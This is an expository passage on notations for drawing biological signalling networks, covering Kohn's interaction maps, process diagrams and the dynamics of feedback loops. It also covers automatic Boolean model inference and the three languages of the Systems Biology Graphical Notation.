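Anyone can read a single reaction in a process diagram with little instruction, because the diagram shows the molecule in full before and after the reaction. Readers of Kohn's maps first have to learn the symbols and then work out which complex a dot stands for, sometimes by following several lines back to their boxes.

Interaction maps, however, are better for questions about one protein. A biologist who wants to know everything that Sos does can start from its single box on an interaction map, but has to search a process diagram for every copy. Kohn and Aladjem (2006), in *Circuit diagrams for biological networks*, discuss this problem in the largest process diagram of the time, a map of signalling from EGFR and related receptors with 322 molecular species and 211 reactions. They also note that a reader must compare all the small modification marks on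 two boxes to see what a kinase has changed, and that although the map has plenty of references, it is hard to find the one that supports a particular reaction.

Kohn's notation has no symbol for an active molecule, because a protein can be active towards one target and inactive towards another. Process diagrams mark an active molecule with a dashed outline, which is quicker to read but doesn't show which targets the molecule is active towards.

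The most serious dispute was over combinatorial explosion. Kitano's group set out the notation formally in *Using process diagrams for the graphical representation of biological networks* (2005), and Blinov and colleagues wrote their letter about the 356 species in response. One figure in the 2005 paper shows the same five proteins with 18 species and 32 reactions. Blinov and colleagues argue that so few are enough only under special assumptions, such as that a pair of receptors never holds more than one helper protein at a time. In their own work, they had to drop these assumptions to predict accurately how the network behaves over time.

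They proposed drawing rules instead. A rule, such as "Grb2 binds to the receptor if this site has a phosphate group", shows only the features that matter for an interaction and covers every molecule that has them. The Grb2 rule generates 312 of the 3,749 reactions. Kohn's group later pointed out that a line on a combinatorial map works in much the same way, and drew the whole network on one small map.

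In a reply printed with the letter, Kitano and colleagues explain that the small figure was only meant to illustrate the style. They intended their large map to be comprehensive, but only for interactions confirmed by experiment. They add that rules are less suitable when an experimenter has measured one phosphorylated form of a protein and wants to mark the result on the map, because a rule that covers hundreds of forms has no place for that result until someone expands the rule.

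Both replies are reasonable, because one group wanted to predict behaviour and the other to record findings. But when a process diagram omits a state, readers can't tell whether the state doesn't occur or nobody has looked for it. Heuristic maps at least have a stated convention that a combination is possible until someone shows otherwise.

In January 2006 Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues wrote in *Molecular interaction maps of bioregulatory networks* that they were now confident their notation was suitable as a standard. Kohn and colleagues made the fullest argument for it that October, in the review that introduced the three interpretations. They redrew one of Kitano's process diagrams as an explicit map with almost exactly the same reactions, and derived the equations for a simulation from it. They then turned part of the large receptor map into a heuristic map on a single page. They concluded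 that one notation could serve for simulation, for organising information and for networks with too many states to list, and that this justified the effort of learning it.

The redrawn process diagram is good evidence that Kohn's notation can express what Kitano's can, at least when every state is listed. The single page is weaker evidence because the group left out some reactions to keep it legible. The only evidence Kohn had offered that other people would find the maps readable was his group's experience that they were very useful to someone who had learned the conventions.

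Outsiders were more critical. Dori and Choder (2007), in *Conceptual Modeling in Systems Biology Fosters Empirical Findings*, objected that most of Kohn's 20 or so symbols were too specialised, and that process diagrams become unmanageable as networks grow. They were promoting their own method, and their example of an overly specialised symbol, the transport of a protein into the nucleus, is Kohn's general arrow for conversion applied to one case. Blinov and colleagues had already made the same point about process diagrams.

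Kohn and Aladjem had acknowledged that different notations might suit different purposes. The Systems Biology Graphical Notation, which Kitano's group helped start in 2005, eventually took this approach by defining a separate language for each style.

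## Why a wiring diagram does not show how a feedback network behaves

Kohn's and Kitano's notations record which molecules act on which. By the early 2000s, biologists who modeled cells mathematically were arguing that this was not enough to explain what a network does. Tyson, Chen and Novak (2003), in *Sniffers, buzzers, toggles and blinkers*, complained that people often explained a cell's control systems with diagrams and "informal hand-waving arguments", which were too imprecise for complex networks. Like Lazebnik, they wanted a quantitative language.

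The arrows in a wiring diagram show only what is connected to what. A network's behaviour also depends on rates, thresholds (how much of a molecule it takes to have an effect) and delays. Leaving these out matters most in networks with feedback, because their values determine whether a change comes back around the loop larger or smaller.

### Two genes that repress each other

Suppose that genes X and Y each carry the instructions for a protein that represses the other gene. The drawing has two nodes and two blunt bars. If x and y are the amounts of the two proteins, a simple model is

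dx/dt = a/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = a/(1 + x²) − y

Here dx/dt is the rate of change of x. The cell makes X's protein at a rate a when there is no y, and more slowly as y builds up. It loses the protein at a rate equal to the amount present. The square makes repression weak at first and then steep, as might happen if two copies of the repressor had to bind to the DNA together.

The network is in a steady state when both rates of change are zero, so that x(1 + y²) = a and y(1 + x²) = a. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (x − y)(1 − xy) = 0, which leaves two possibilities:

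- If x = y, then x + x³ = a. This always has exactly one solution, which is about 0.68 when a = 1 and 1.38 when a = 4.
- If xy = 1, then x + y = a. Two different positive numbers can have a product of 1 and a sum of a only if a is greater than 2. When a = 4 the numbers are 3.73 and 0.27, and either protein can be the abundant one.

So there is one steady state when a = 1 and three when a = 4. The balanced state at a = 4 is unstable. If x rises by 0.01, the level at which y would settle falls by about 0.013, which raises the level at which x would settle by about 0.017. The disturbance grows each time it goes round the loop, until one gene is nearly off. When a = 1, the same rise in x shrinks to 0.004 after one trip round the loop, and the disturbance dies out.

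With a = 4, a cell that starts with slightly more x than y ends up near (3.73, 0.27), and a cell that starts with slightly more y ends up near (0.27, 3.73). With a = 1, every cell ends up at (0.68, 0.68). The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, and so is the sign of the loop, which is positive because it contains two inhibitions.

The square matters too, because without it the steady states satisfy x + xy = a and y + xy = a. Then x must equal y, and there is only one steady state however large a is.

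Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, used a more general version of these equations to build switches in bacteria. They made six versions, each with the same arrangement of two mutually repressing genes and a gene for a fluorescent protein that the cell makes in only one of the two states. They added a chemical that pushes cells into the glowing state and removed it after six hours. Five hours later, five of the versions were still glowing and one had gone dark. The failed version differed from one of the successful ones in a short stretch of DNA that affects how much of one repressor the cell makes. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the two genes in the failed version were out of balance, which in their model leaves only one stable state.

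A cell can also change a network's behaviour without changing its wiring. In *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026) modelled two genes that repress each other and two chemicals that each disable one of the repressors. When they raised the two concentrations at different rates, the network repeatedly gained and lost its second stable state.

### Thresholds and delays

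Tyson and colleagues examined a series of small networks and placed each wiring diagram beside a graph of response against signal. The same diagram can correspond to different curves, even for a network without feedback. For example, a kinase phosphorylates a protein such as ERK, and a phosphatase removes the phosphate. In the simplest version, each enzyme works at a rate proportional to the amount of its target. With the review's parameter values, raising the signal (the kinase) from 0.9 to 1.1 units increases the phosphorylated share of the protein from 47% to 52%. In another version, both enzymes are nearly saturated, meaning that extra target barely speeds them up. The same rise in signal then increases the share from 27% to 72%.

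Positive feedback can make a network's response to a signal abrupt and hard to reverse. As the signal increases, the response stays low until the signal passes a critical value, and then jumps. In a toggle switch, the response drops again only after the signal falls well below that value. In a one-way switch, it stays high even when the signal disappears, which suits irreversible events such as the maturation of a frog's egg or cell death.

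Delays matter most in negative feedback. A loop of two components, X → R ⊣ X, may oscillate for a while but always settles. A third component, as in X → Y → R ⊣ X, delays the feedback, so the network can repeatedly overshoot its steady state. Whether it does depends on the parameter values. In the review's example, the oscillations continue only for signals of intermediate strength. The negative feedback loop of Raf, MEK and ERK has three components, so its diagram is compatible with either settling or continued oscillation. Researchers have proposed negative feedback as a cause of oscillations in MAP kinase pathways.

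The models also made testable predictions. One model of yeast predicted that a toggle switch controls the start and finish of cell division, and a later experiment confirmed that cells could be in either of two stable states under the same conditions.

### Same wiring, different behaviour

Guet, Elowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Combinatorial Synthesis of Genetic Networks*, compared wiring with behaviour across many networks in living bacteria. They used the genes for LacI, TetR and CI, three proteins that control other genes. They attached each gene to one of five promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Each promoter responds to one of the three proteins, so the choice of promoters sets the wiring and allows 5³ = 125 possible networks. CI also represses a gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers grew the bacteria with and without two chemicals (IPTG, which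 disables LacI, and aTc, which disables TetR) and recorded when the cells glowed.

The 30 sequenced networks had 13 different wirings. Networks D016 and D052 had different wirings, but both glowed only when neither IPTG nor aTc was present. D038 had the same wiring as D052 but glowed only when aTc was present and IPTG was absent.

On/off reasoning explains how D038 behaves. TetR represses its own gene and the gene for LacI. This keeps LacI scarce, so the cell makes CI, which keeps it from glowing. Adding aTc disables TetR, so LacI builds up and shuts off CI production. The cell then glows, unless IPTG has also disabled LacI.

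In D052, LacI and TetR swap roles. The same reasoning wrongly predicts that the cell will glow when IPTG is present and aTc is absent. Guet and colleagues point to a difference in thresholds. It takes less TetR to shut off the gene for CI than LacI to shut off the gene for TetR, so the small amount of TetR the cell still makes shuts off the gene for CI, and the cell glows with neither chemical present. They could not work out from the wiring why adding IPTG brings CI back.

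D038 and D052 have identical diagrams only when the proteins are left unnamed. Naming the proteins would distinguish the two networks but would not show the difference in thresholds. Mutations are another possible explanation, since the construction method introduced some and they altered at least three networks. To check, the researchers rebuilt several networks and tested them in a second strain of bacteria. Six of seven copies of D052 and five of seven copies of D038 behaved as the originals had in that strain.

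*Network motifs: structure does not determine function* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) made the same case by simulation. A motif is a small pattern that occurs more often in a real network than in randomly rewired versions of it, and some biologists hoped that each motif would have a characteristic function. Ingram and colleagues chose the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two target genes. They wrote about 30 equations for each of five variants, four of them based on examples from yeast, and simulated them with steady signals, simultaneous hour-long pulses and staggered pulses.

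They found no characteristic behaviour. One variant passed its two inputs through to the outputs, one responded only if both inputs were present, and another responded to either. This is weaker evidence against diagrams than the subtitle suggests, because several variants differ in which arrows activate and which repress, and an ordinary drawing with signs would show that. The most telling comparison is between the two variants in which every arrow activates. Their drawings are identical, but in one both regulators must bind before the gene turns on, while in the other either is enough. A notation could easily add a symbol for "and" or "or" to distinguish them.

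### What the wiring does determine

Some behaviour does follow from the signs of the arrows. *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif* (Mangan and Alon, 2003) analyses a three-gene pattern in which X regulates Z both directly and through Y. Each of the three arrows can be positive or negative, which gives eight types. In four of them, the direct and indirect routes have the same overall sign, and Z responds with a delay when X changes in one direction, such as turning on, but not in the other. The other four speed up the response in one direction only.

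Suppose that all three arrows are positive and Z is made only when both X and Y are present. When X turns on, production of Z starts only after Y has built up, but when X turns off, production stops at once. A brief burst of X therefore has no effect on Z. If either X or Y is enough to produce Z, the delay comes when X turns off instead. The signs narrow down the behaviour, but a reader also needs to know how the inputs combine. A later paper, *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs*, attributes the pattern's main behaviours to how the inputs combine and to the difference in delay between the two routes.

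In 1980 René Thomas conjectured that a network can have more than one steady state, and so act as a switch, only if it contains a positive feedback loop. Christophe Soulé proved this for a very broad class of equations in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity* (2004). The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the two-gene example, the loop is positive for every value of a, but there is only one steady state when a = 1. A biologist can therefore use a signed drawing to rule out a switch but not to establish one.

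The rule needs refinement for drawings of reactions, such as process diagrams. When two molecules bind, each uses up the other, which counts as mutual inhibition and therefore as a positive loop. For this reason alone, almost every reaction network has a positive loop, so the rule can rarely rule out multiple steady states. Baudier, Fages and Soliman (2018), in *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels*, applied stricter conditions, such as requiring that a loop not use the same reaction twice. Their program checked 506 published models in less than 0.05 seconds each and ruled out multiple steady states in 160 of them. It also ruled them out in a model of ERK signalling with 33 kinds of molecule and many positive loops. However, the result can depend on how the modeller wrote the reactions, particularly on whether the temporary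 complex of an enzyme and its target has its own node.

Other researchers have looked for broader links between structure and behaviour. Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005), in *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, found that the small wiring patterns most common in several real networks also tend to recover best from small disturbances. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, accept that wiring does not strongly determine which pattern of gene activity a small network produces, but argue that it does determine more general properties, such as the lengths of the network's possible repeating cycles. A biologist could not use either result to determine whether a particular pair of mutually repressing genes forms a switch.

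### Turning a map into a model

If a drawing leaves out the numbers, one option is to build a model that doesn't need them. In a Boolean model, each molecule is either on (1) or off (0), and a rule made of AND, OR and NOT determines its next value from the molecules that act on it. Aghamiri, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Automated inference of Boolean models from molecular interaction maps using CaSQ*, describe a program that writes such rules automatically from process diagrams made in CellDesigner. It works in four steps:

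1. It simplifies the map by merging or deleting nodes that don't pass a signal on. For example, if an inactive form of a protein appears only as the starting point of one reaction, and the product has the same name, the program deletes the inactive form.
2. It redraws the reactions as influences. Everything that enters or promotes a reaction has a positive influence on the products, and every inhibitor has a negative one.
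3. It writes the rules. A reaction is on if all its inputs are on, at least one of its catalysts is on and all its inhibitors are off. A molecule is on if at least one reaction that produces it is on.
4. It tidies up the names and can remove parts of the map that are not connected to the rest.

For a map in which MEK catalyses the change from ERK to phosphorylated ERK and a drug inhibits that reaction, the result could be as simple as

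phosphorylated ERK = active MEK AND NOT drug

The conversion has to assume things that the map doesn't contain, such as that any single catalyst is enough. Aghamiri and colleagues chose this OR rule because biologists rarely know whether two activators must act together, and they expect modellers to correct the exceptions by hand. But the difference between requiring both activators and requiring only one gave Ingram's two all-positive variants opposite behaviours.

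The program also does not model reactions using up their inputs. If a map shows a phosphatase as the catalyst that turns phosphorylated ERK back into ERK, the phosphatase helps to produce ERK in the model but does not switch phosphorylated ERK off. Aghamiri and colleagues considered inferring such hidden inhibitions, as another program does, but decided to include only the inhibitions drawn on the map.

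Any Boolean model involves two further assumptions. The first is that each gene is either on or off, so the model cannot include the parameter a. In the two-gene example, the rules "X is on if Y is off" and "Y is on if X is off" give two stable states, which is right for a = 4 but wrong for a = 1. The second is the timing of updates, which the modeller must choose. If both genes start off and the program updates them together, they both turn on, then both turn off, and repeat this cycle forever. If the program updates one gene at a time, the first gene updated turns on, stays on and keeps the other off.

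CaSQ took about five seconds to convert a map of Alzheimer's disease with 1,361 components. To test its accuracy, Aghamiri and colleagues compared two of the automatic models with models that other researchers had built by hand from the same maps. For mast cells, a type of immune cell, the automatic model reproduced the effects of removing either of two proteins. Across the 30 components that the two models shared, the hand-built model had nine distinct stable states. The automatic model matched three of these exactly and came within one or two components of the rest. It also had more than 43,000 other stable states, mainly because it had many more inputs.

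The second comparison used a map of MAP kinase signalling and six published findings that the hand-built model reproduced. The automatic model agreed with three, partly agreed with two and failed on one, though in two of the three agreements it lacked one of the components in the scenario. The failure was on a basic behaviour. Permanently active Ras or Raf should turn on ERK and make the cell divide, but in the automatic model ERK stayed off. Aghamiri and colleagues call the rules preliminary and say that a modeller still has to adjust them, but starting from an automatic draft may save a lot of work, and a wrong prediction can help the modeller decide which rules to check first.

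### Adding behaviour to the drawing

The simplest addition is to label each arrow with a number, as Kohn did with the rate constants on his explicit maps. But the number has to be a constant in an equation, not just the strength of an effect. When a = 4, a small increase in y lowers the level at which x settles by 1.87 times that increase if y is the scarce protein, and by 0.13 times if y is the abundant one. A weight on the arrow from Y to X that was right in one stable state would be badly wrong in the other, just as the weights in an attribution graph apply to one prompt.

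Few readers can work out a loop's behaviour from its constants, so it helps to plot it. Tyson and colleagues placed the drawing, the rate curves and the response curve side by side, an early example of what philosophers later called dynamic mechanistic explanation. For the two genes, the response curve would show the steady level of x against a, as one line that splits into two stable branches at a = 2. Tyson and colleagues hoped that their graphs would improve readers' intuition, but they did not test this.

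The curves also depend on the equations used to model the network. Yang and colleagues modelled a gene that activates itself, using each of two common formulas for how proteins bind to DNA. When the proteins did little to help each other bind, one formula gave two stable states at low concentrations of the controlling chemical and the other gave only one. A figure with a response curve should therefore state the equations behind it.

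Animating a diagram to show change over time may not help readers. *From hands to minds* (Kang and Tversky, 2016) describes an earlier survey, co-written by Tversky, of studies that compared animated and still graphics with the same information. The survey found no benefit from animation and suggested three possible reasons: too much moves at once, most animations run continuously instead of dividing a process into natural steps, and showing a change does not explain its cause.

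Kang and Tversky's own experiment tested gesture as another way to convey action. Each of 59 university students watched one of two videos about how a car engine works, which had the same script and labelled diagram. In one video the speaker's gestures imitated the actions of the parts, and in the other they showed the parts' shapes and positions. Students who had seen the action gestures conveyed more about how the engine works when they drew and explained it. An engine has visible parts that move in a fixed order, so the result may not carry over to molecules. But it does suggest that a lecturer explaining a feedback loop should act out the rise of one protein and the fall of the other while pointing to the diagram. The survey suggests that a printed figure should break the same process into a few captioned stills.

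## The Systems Biology Graphical Notation and its three languages

### How the project began

In 2005 a group of biochemists, modellers and computer scientists began work on the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN). Some earlier notations were popular, but none had become a standard for the whole field. The founders thought this was partly because their inventors had done no more than propose them or build them into a program.

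Several of SBGN's founders had helped develop SBML, a file format for models of cells. That work had taught them that a standard is very hard to establish without a deliberate effort to involve its future users and get them to agree, so they developed SBGN through workshops and an open mailing list. Their top-ranked goal for the notation was freedom from intellectual property restrictions.

The first version appeared in 2009 with 39 authors, including Kohn and Kitano. The group defined three languages instead of choosing between the two men's notations. Process Description draws on CellDesigner, the software from Kitano's group, and on a similar editor from Edinburgh. Entity Relationship largely follows Kohn's maps. Activity Flow resembles the simple arrow drawings in most papers on signalling.

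Tom Freeman and Peter Ghazal of the University of Edinburgh were among SBGN's 39 authors, but a year later they published a competing notation. In *The mEPN scheme*, Freeman, Raza and colleagues (2010) write that they had refined it mainly by drawing process diagrams of immune signalling, and that biologists agreed on the need to formalise pathway diagrams but were still debating how.

### The design rules

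The founders wanted people to be able to memorise the notation, so they kept the symbols few and gave each one a single meaning within its language. For example, Process Description has one shape for all large molecules, including proteins, DNA and complex sugars. *Systems biology graphical notation* (Balci, Rougny and colleagues, 2026), the current specification of that language, explains that a separate shape for each kind would have led to far too many symbols. A mapmaker can show the kind with a small label such as "mt:prot", for "material type: protein".

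A symbol's position and colour have no meaning, and neither does the thickness of a line. Two maps with the same symbols and links are equivalent, even if one runs down the page and the other across it. Mapmakers can still use colour to help readers. One of the 2009 examples, which shows how a nerve makes a muscle contract, uses blue for catalysed reactions and orange for transport, but a black-and-white copy would mean the same thing.

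There are small exceptions. Position matters when a molecule is drawn inside the border of a compartment, such as a mitochondrion, because the molecule then belongs to that compartment. When a molecule appears more than once on a Process Description map, each copy needs a clone marker, which is a band along the bottom in a different shade, texture or colour from the rest of the symbol.

### MEK, ERK and an inhibitor drawn three ways

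The founders illustrated the three languages by drawing the same small system in each. In that system, MEK phosphorylates ERK at two amino acids, a threonine and a tyrosine, and the drug U0126 inhibits MEK.

**Process Description** shows ERK four times, once for each combination of the two sites. Each rounded rectangle is a pool, meaning all the molecules that the map treats as identical. Small capsules on its border give the state of each site. In the current version, "P@T" could mean that the threonine has a phosphate group, and "@T" that it has none. Small squares represent processes. A line runs into each square from the form of ERK that the process uses up, and an arrow runs out to the form it produces. Another line, from MEK, ends at the square in a circle, which means catalysis. Four processes, each adding one phosphate group, are enough to connect the four forms:

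- ERK → ERK with P at the threonine → ERK with P at both sites
- ERK → ERK with P at the tyrosine → ERK with P at both sites

U0126 and MEK combine into a complex in a separate process. No catalysis line starts from this complex, so MEK has no effect on ERK while the drug is attached. The map has no blunt bar for the inhibition, so readers have to infer that the drug leaves less free MEK.

**Entity Relationship** shows ERK once, with a capsule on its border for each site. The rest of the map is a set of rules, which Sorokin, Le Novère and colleagues (2015), in *Systems Biology Graphical Notation*, describe as essentially independent of each other. For this system the rules could be:

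1. ERK's threonine can carry a phosphate group.
2. ERK's tyrosine can carry a phosphate group.
3. MEK stimulates each of these changes.
4. U0126 can bind to MEK.
5. While U0126 is bound, it inhibits MEK's effect on ERK.

To draw the first two rules, the mapmaker runs an arrow from a capsule containing "P" to each site. Lines from MEK to those two arrows express the third rule, and a line between U0126 and MEK expresses the fourth. For the fifth, the mapmaker puts two black dots on the line between U0126 and MEK to represent the bound pair, as Kohn did. An inhibition line runs from each dot to one of the lines by which MEK stimulates a change in ERK. The map needs two dots because only one influence may start from each.

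**Activity Flow** needs only three rectangles and two links:

U0126 ⊣ MEK → ERK

Each rectangle represents an activity, and one molecule can have several. For example, the receptor EGFR binds a signalling molecule outside the cell and acts as a kinase inside it. *Systems Biology Graphical Notation* (Mi, Schreiber and colleagues, 2015) lets the mapmaker draw these as two activities or one. The map of MEK and ERK contains no phosphate groups, sites or complexes.

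### The main glyphs

Glyphs are symbols with fixed meanings. The languages share many of them, but the meaning can change from one language to another:

| Glyph | Process Description | Entity Relationship | Activity Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded rectangle | Large molecule in one state | Any entity, usually covering all its states | Label: the activity comes from a large molecule |
| Rectangle | Label with extra information | Label with extra information | Activity |
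| Rectangle with cut corners | Complex | | Label: the activity comes from a complex |
| Capsule on a border | State of a site | Site or other property that can change | |
| Small square | Process | | |
| Black dot | Binding | Result of a rule, such as a bound pair | |
| Line ending in a circle | Catalysis | | |
| Line ending in an open arrowhead | Stimulation | Stimulation | Positive influence |
| Line ending in a bar | Inhibition | Inhibition | Negative influence |
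| Line ending in a diamond | Effect that may be positive, negative or both | Effect that may be positive, negative or both | Unknown influence |
| Elongated hexagon | Phenotype (an observable outcome) | Phenotype | Phenotype |

All three languages also have a glyph for a stimulus that the target needs in order to occur, and the operators AND, OR and NOT. With these operators, a mapmaker can show whether a gene needs both of its activators or just one, a difference that changed the behaviour of Ingram and colleagues' simulated networks. Entity Relationship and Activity Flow have a delay operator, which marks a delay without giving its length.

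Process Description has glyphs that let a biologist draw a partly understood pathway without guessing. An ellipse represents a molecule of unknown type, and a special process glyph represents a process that may not exist. Another process glyph represents known steps that the mapmaker has left out.

Another glyph, the "empty set", is a circle with a slash through it that represents a source or destination outside the map. It can be used to avoid the problem Kitano's group had with the arrow from a gene to its RNA, which implies that the gene turns into RNA. The RNA can instead come from an empty set, with the gene attached to the process as an influence. Balci and colleagues explain that an arrow with a loose end wouldn't work because readers might think it pointed to a nearby molecule.

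### What each language loses

Process Description draws a protein separately for each of its states, so it is the language most prone to combinatorial explosion. A third site on ERK would double the number of forms on a Process Description map, whereas an Entity Relationship map would need only one more site and the rules that govern it.

Process Description also repeats common molecules such as ATP to avoid long lines across the map. Balci and colleagues recommend doing this sparingly, because it breaks up the network and leaves readers with more nodes to piece together. The language also has trouble showing differences in activity. It can show a signalling molecule binding to a receptor, but the founders note that it needs extra markup to show that the complex is more active than the receptor alone.

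Entity Relationship avoids the repetition by treating rules as independent. Sorokin and colleagues suggest thinking of each rule as the conclusion of one experiment, so a biologist can add a new finding without redrawing every state it affects. However, this makes the order of events hard to see. The rules above don't indicate whether MEK usually phosphorylates the threonine or the tyrosine first. A mapmaker could add a rule that a phosphate group on the tyrosine stimulates phosphorylation of the threonine, but readers would still have to work out the sequence themselves. In Process Description, the mapmaker could show the sequence by leaving out the form with a phosphate group only on the threonine.

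The founders also found it hard to use Entity Relationship to show molecules being created, destroyed or moved. The 2015 version handles this with special labels for existence and location. For example, a protein's move to the nucleus is shown as a new value for its location.

Like informal arrows, Activity Flow does not specify the mechanism, which helps when nobody knows it yet. For example, Mi and colleagues draw a positive influence from PPARδ, a protein that controls genes in brown fat, to the expression of the gene Twist-1, without needing to know the steps in between. The founders thought that Activity Flow maps should accompany more detailed maps wherever possible.

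A more precise language also gives the mapmaker more chances to be wrong. The first example in the Process Description specification shows Ras catalysing the phosphorylation of Raf. But Ras is not a kinase, and it activates Raf by bringing it to the membrane. An Activity Flow arrow from Ras to Raf would have been correct, and so would the more general stimulation glyph in Process Description. Still, the formal notation makes the mistake visible, because a reader who knows that the circle means catalysis can check the claim.

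### Why there are three languages

The founders considered whether the three languages could, in principle, be merged into one, and gave two reasons against it. First, a diagram showing every reaction and interaction would usually be too cluttered to understand. Second, the languages describe a system in fundamentally different ways, so combining them would make the meaning of the symbols less reliable.

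The second reason is stronger because software can reduce clutter by hiding part of a map, but it can't keep readers from being confused when a rounded rectangle means both "ERK with no phosphate groups" and "ERK in any state". Kohn's group had accepted this kind of ambiguity when they gave one notation three interpretations. With SBGN, readers still have to know which language a map uses, but the other glyphs usually make that clear.

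Three languages take longer to learn than one. The founders pointed out that electronics engineers also use several kinds of diagram, such as block diagrams and circuit diagrams, and hoped that symbols shared between the languages would make them easier to learn. They acknowledged that the overlap was small, mostly limited to the lines for stimulation and inhibition and the labels on nodes.

### Translating between the languages

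The founders expected that software would often be able to generate Activity Flow maps from the other two kinds. *Translation of SBGN maps* (Vogt, Czauderna and Schreiber, 2013) presents a tool that does this for Process Description maps, but finds that fully automatic translation would be too inflexible. One process can be translated into several different sets of influences, and the right choice depends on what the user wants to show.

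Their tool therefore offers four templates, along with detailed settings that users can change. The templates would translate hexokinase's conversion of glucose to glucose 6-phosphate as follows:

- **Enzyme activities:** hexokinase has a positive influence on glucose 6-phosphate and an unknown influence on glucose.
- **Metabolite activities:** glucose influences glucose 6-phosphate, and hexokinase disappears.
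- **Combined activities:** the starting materials and hexokinase lead to glucose 6-phosphate through an AND operator.
- **Simple enzyme activities:** hexokinase influences the enzyme that catalyses the next step, and the metabolites disappear.

Each result is smaller or simpler in some way and leaves out different information, but some information is lost whichever template the user chooses. Activity Flow has no glyph for a multimer, a group of identical molecules bound together, so the tool replaces it with an ordinary activity. The tool also drops the sources and destinations outside the map.

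The user must also decide how to treat proteins with several states. The tool can merge all forms of ERK into one activity and discard the phosphate groups, or keep the forms separate and add their states to their names. If the user merges them, the enzyme template would give MEK two influences on the same node, one positive because MEK helps produce phosphorylated ERK, and one unknown because it also helps use up the unphosphorylated form. The user would have to remove the unknown influence to get the usual MEK → ERK. Vogt and colleagues themselves set the rules by hand for one of their two translations of a MAP kinase cascade.

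U0126 is harder to translate. On the founders' Process Description map, the drug inhibits MEK only by binding to it, so there is no inhibition line to convert. The tool's rules connect the inputs of a process to its products, and enzymes to both, but no rule makes one input an inhibitor of another. The translated map would lack the link U0126 ⊣ MEK, which is half of the founders' Activity Flow drawing. CaSQ, a program that derives Boolean models from process diagrams, also leaves out inhibitions that are not drawn.

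The tool displays both maps side by side to help users check the result. It keeps nodes close to their original positions, and selecting a node in one map highlights the matching node in the other.

Translating an Activity Flow map back into a Process Description map can't be fully automatic, because many Process Description maps lead to the same Activity Flow map. The arrow MEK → ERK doesn't show whether MEK phosphorylates ERK, or at how many sites. Mi and colleagues point out that the mechanism behind such an influence may be unknown. A program could treat every arrow from a kinase as phosphorylation at one site, but that would be wrong for ERK. Someone has to find the missing details in the literature or by experiment.

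### Versions since 2009

The founders divided the notation's development into levels because they didn't expect to design a complete one at the first attempt. Each level contains the features that the community has agreed on and considers sufficient for a reasonable range of tasks. The community postpones disputed features to a later level unless they are critical. Within a level, a new version can add glyphs or clarify rules, but older maps should remain valid.

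All three languages are still at Level 1. The specifications of Entity Relationship (Version 2) and Activity Flow (Version 1.2) date from 2015, and *Design considerations for representing systems biology information* (Schreiber and Czauderna, 2022) lists both as current. Process Description has changed more often, going through Versions 1.0 to 1.3 before *Systems Biology Graphical Notation* (Rougny, Touré and colleagues, 2019) introduced Version 2.0. Version 2.0 added an equivalence operator and glyphs for annotations and for the parts of a complex, and changed how a map can refer to a smaller map inside it.

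Version 2.1, which Balci and colleagues published in January 2026, mostly clarifies the text, figures and rules. For instance, mapmakers should now write the name of a phosphorylation site inside its capsule instead of outside, as in "P@257" for a phosphate group at position 257. Some larger questions remain for future levels, including how to draw a molecule that spans two compartments.

### Who uses SBGN

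Process Description is currently the most used of the three languages, according to SBGN's teaching page. This makes sense because it most closely resembles the metabolic maps biologists know from textbooks.

In 2009 the founders listed 14 databases and programs that supported SBGN or were adding support. By 2015 the project's website listed more than 20 programs, according to *Metabolomics, Standards, and Metabolic Modeling for Synthetic Biology in Plants*. The same review names five databases that provided SBGN maps:

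- BioModels, a collection of mathematical models
- MetaCrop, on the metabolism of crop plants
- PANTHER Pathway
- Reactome
- RIMAS, on seed development

Current drawing tools include CellDesigner, Newt, PathVisio, yEd and SBGN-ED. Newt runs in a web browser. SBGN-ED contains Vogt and colleagues' translator and can check a map against the specification. Researchers have used SBGN-ED for projects such as the COVID-19 Disease Map, a collection of maps of how the virus interacts with human cells.

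Drawing a large map still takes a lot of work. Schreiber and Czauderna, who helped develop both SBGN and SBGN-ED, write that placing glyphs one at a time works well for maps of 20 to 30 glyphs but becomes tedious for larger ones. They recommend SBGN Bricks, a set of ready-made patterns for common events such as phosphorylation. To draw the steps from MEK to ERK, a user places the phosphorylation pattern twice, merges the protein that the two copies share and changes the names. Many mapmakers still arrange the finished map by hand because automatic layout is limited.

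These lists show that good software and several major databases support the standard, but they don't show how many biologists use it in their own papers. Hanspers and colleagues' survey of published figures suggests that few do.

### Does SBGN make pathways easier to understand?

No published controlled test appears to have examined whether people understand a pathway better from an SBGN map than from an informal drawing. SBGN's founders wrote that they drew their design principles from "collective hands-on experiences" of developing notations and software, although many of the principles also agreed with research on visual languages and on what users of pathway software need. They added that only use would show how well the languages worked for different groups.

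SBGN's teaching page recommends that beginners redraw a small example map, and reports that this has been very useful in tutorials and university courses. Redrawing may well help people learn the glyphs, but this teaching experience doesn't show that it helps them understand the biology better than an ordinary figure would.

The case for SBGN therefore rests mainly on the problems with informal figures. Touré, Le Novère and colleagues argue in *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways* (2018) that to understand such figures, readers need a long legend or must rely on their own interpretation, which depends largely on context and prior knowledge. Studies of students by Wright's group and Liu support this, but none of those students tried a formal notation, which would have given them more symbols to learn.

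A fair test would give two groups the same facts about a pathway, one as an informal figure and the other as an SBGN map, and ask both the same questions. The result might depend on the question. Readers of the founders' Process Description map should easily list the forms of ERK, which the informal U0126 ⊣ MEK → ERK doesn't show. They might do worse than the other group if asked what U0126 does to ERK, because only the informal drawing has a bar for the inhibition.

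## Storing the model apart from the drawing: SBML, BioPAX and ontologies

SBGN gives each symbol a fixed meaning, but an SBGN map saved as an image is as hard for software to search as an informal figure. Merging two such images that both contain ERK means redrawing them as one. Simulating the pathway requires amounts and rates, which an image of the map doesn't contain.

Around 2000, biologists began to record a pathway's content in a structured file first and then derive drawings and equations from it. The file is a stored model, a machine-readable record of the pathway kept separate from the positions, colours and shapes used to draw it. SBML became the main standard for simulation, and BioPAX for exchanging data between databases.

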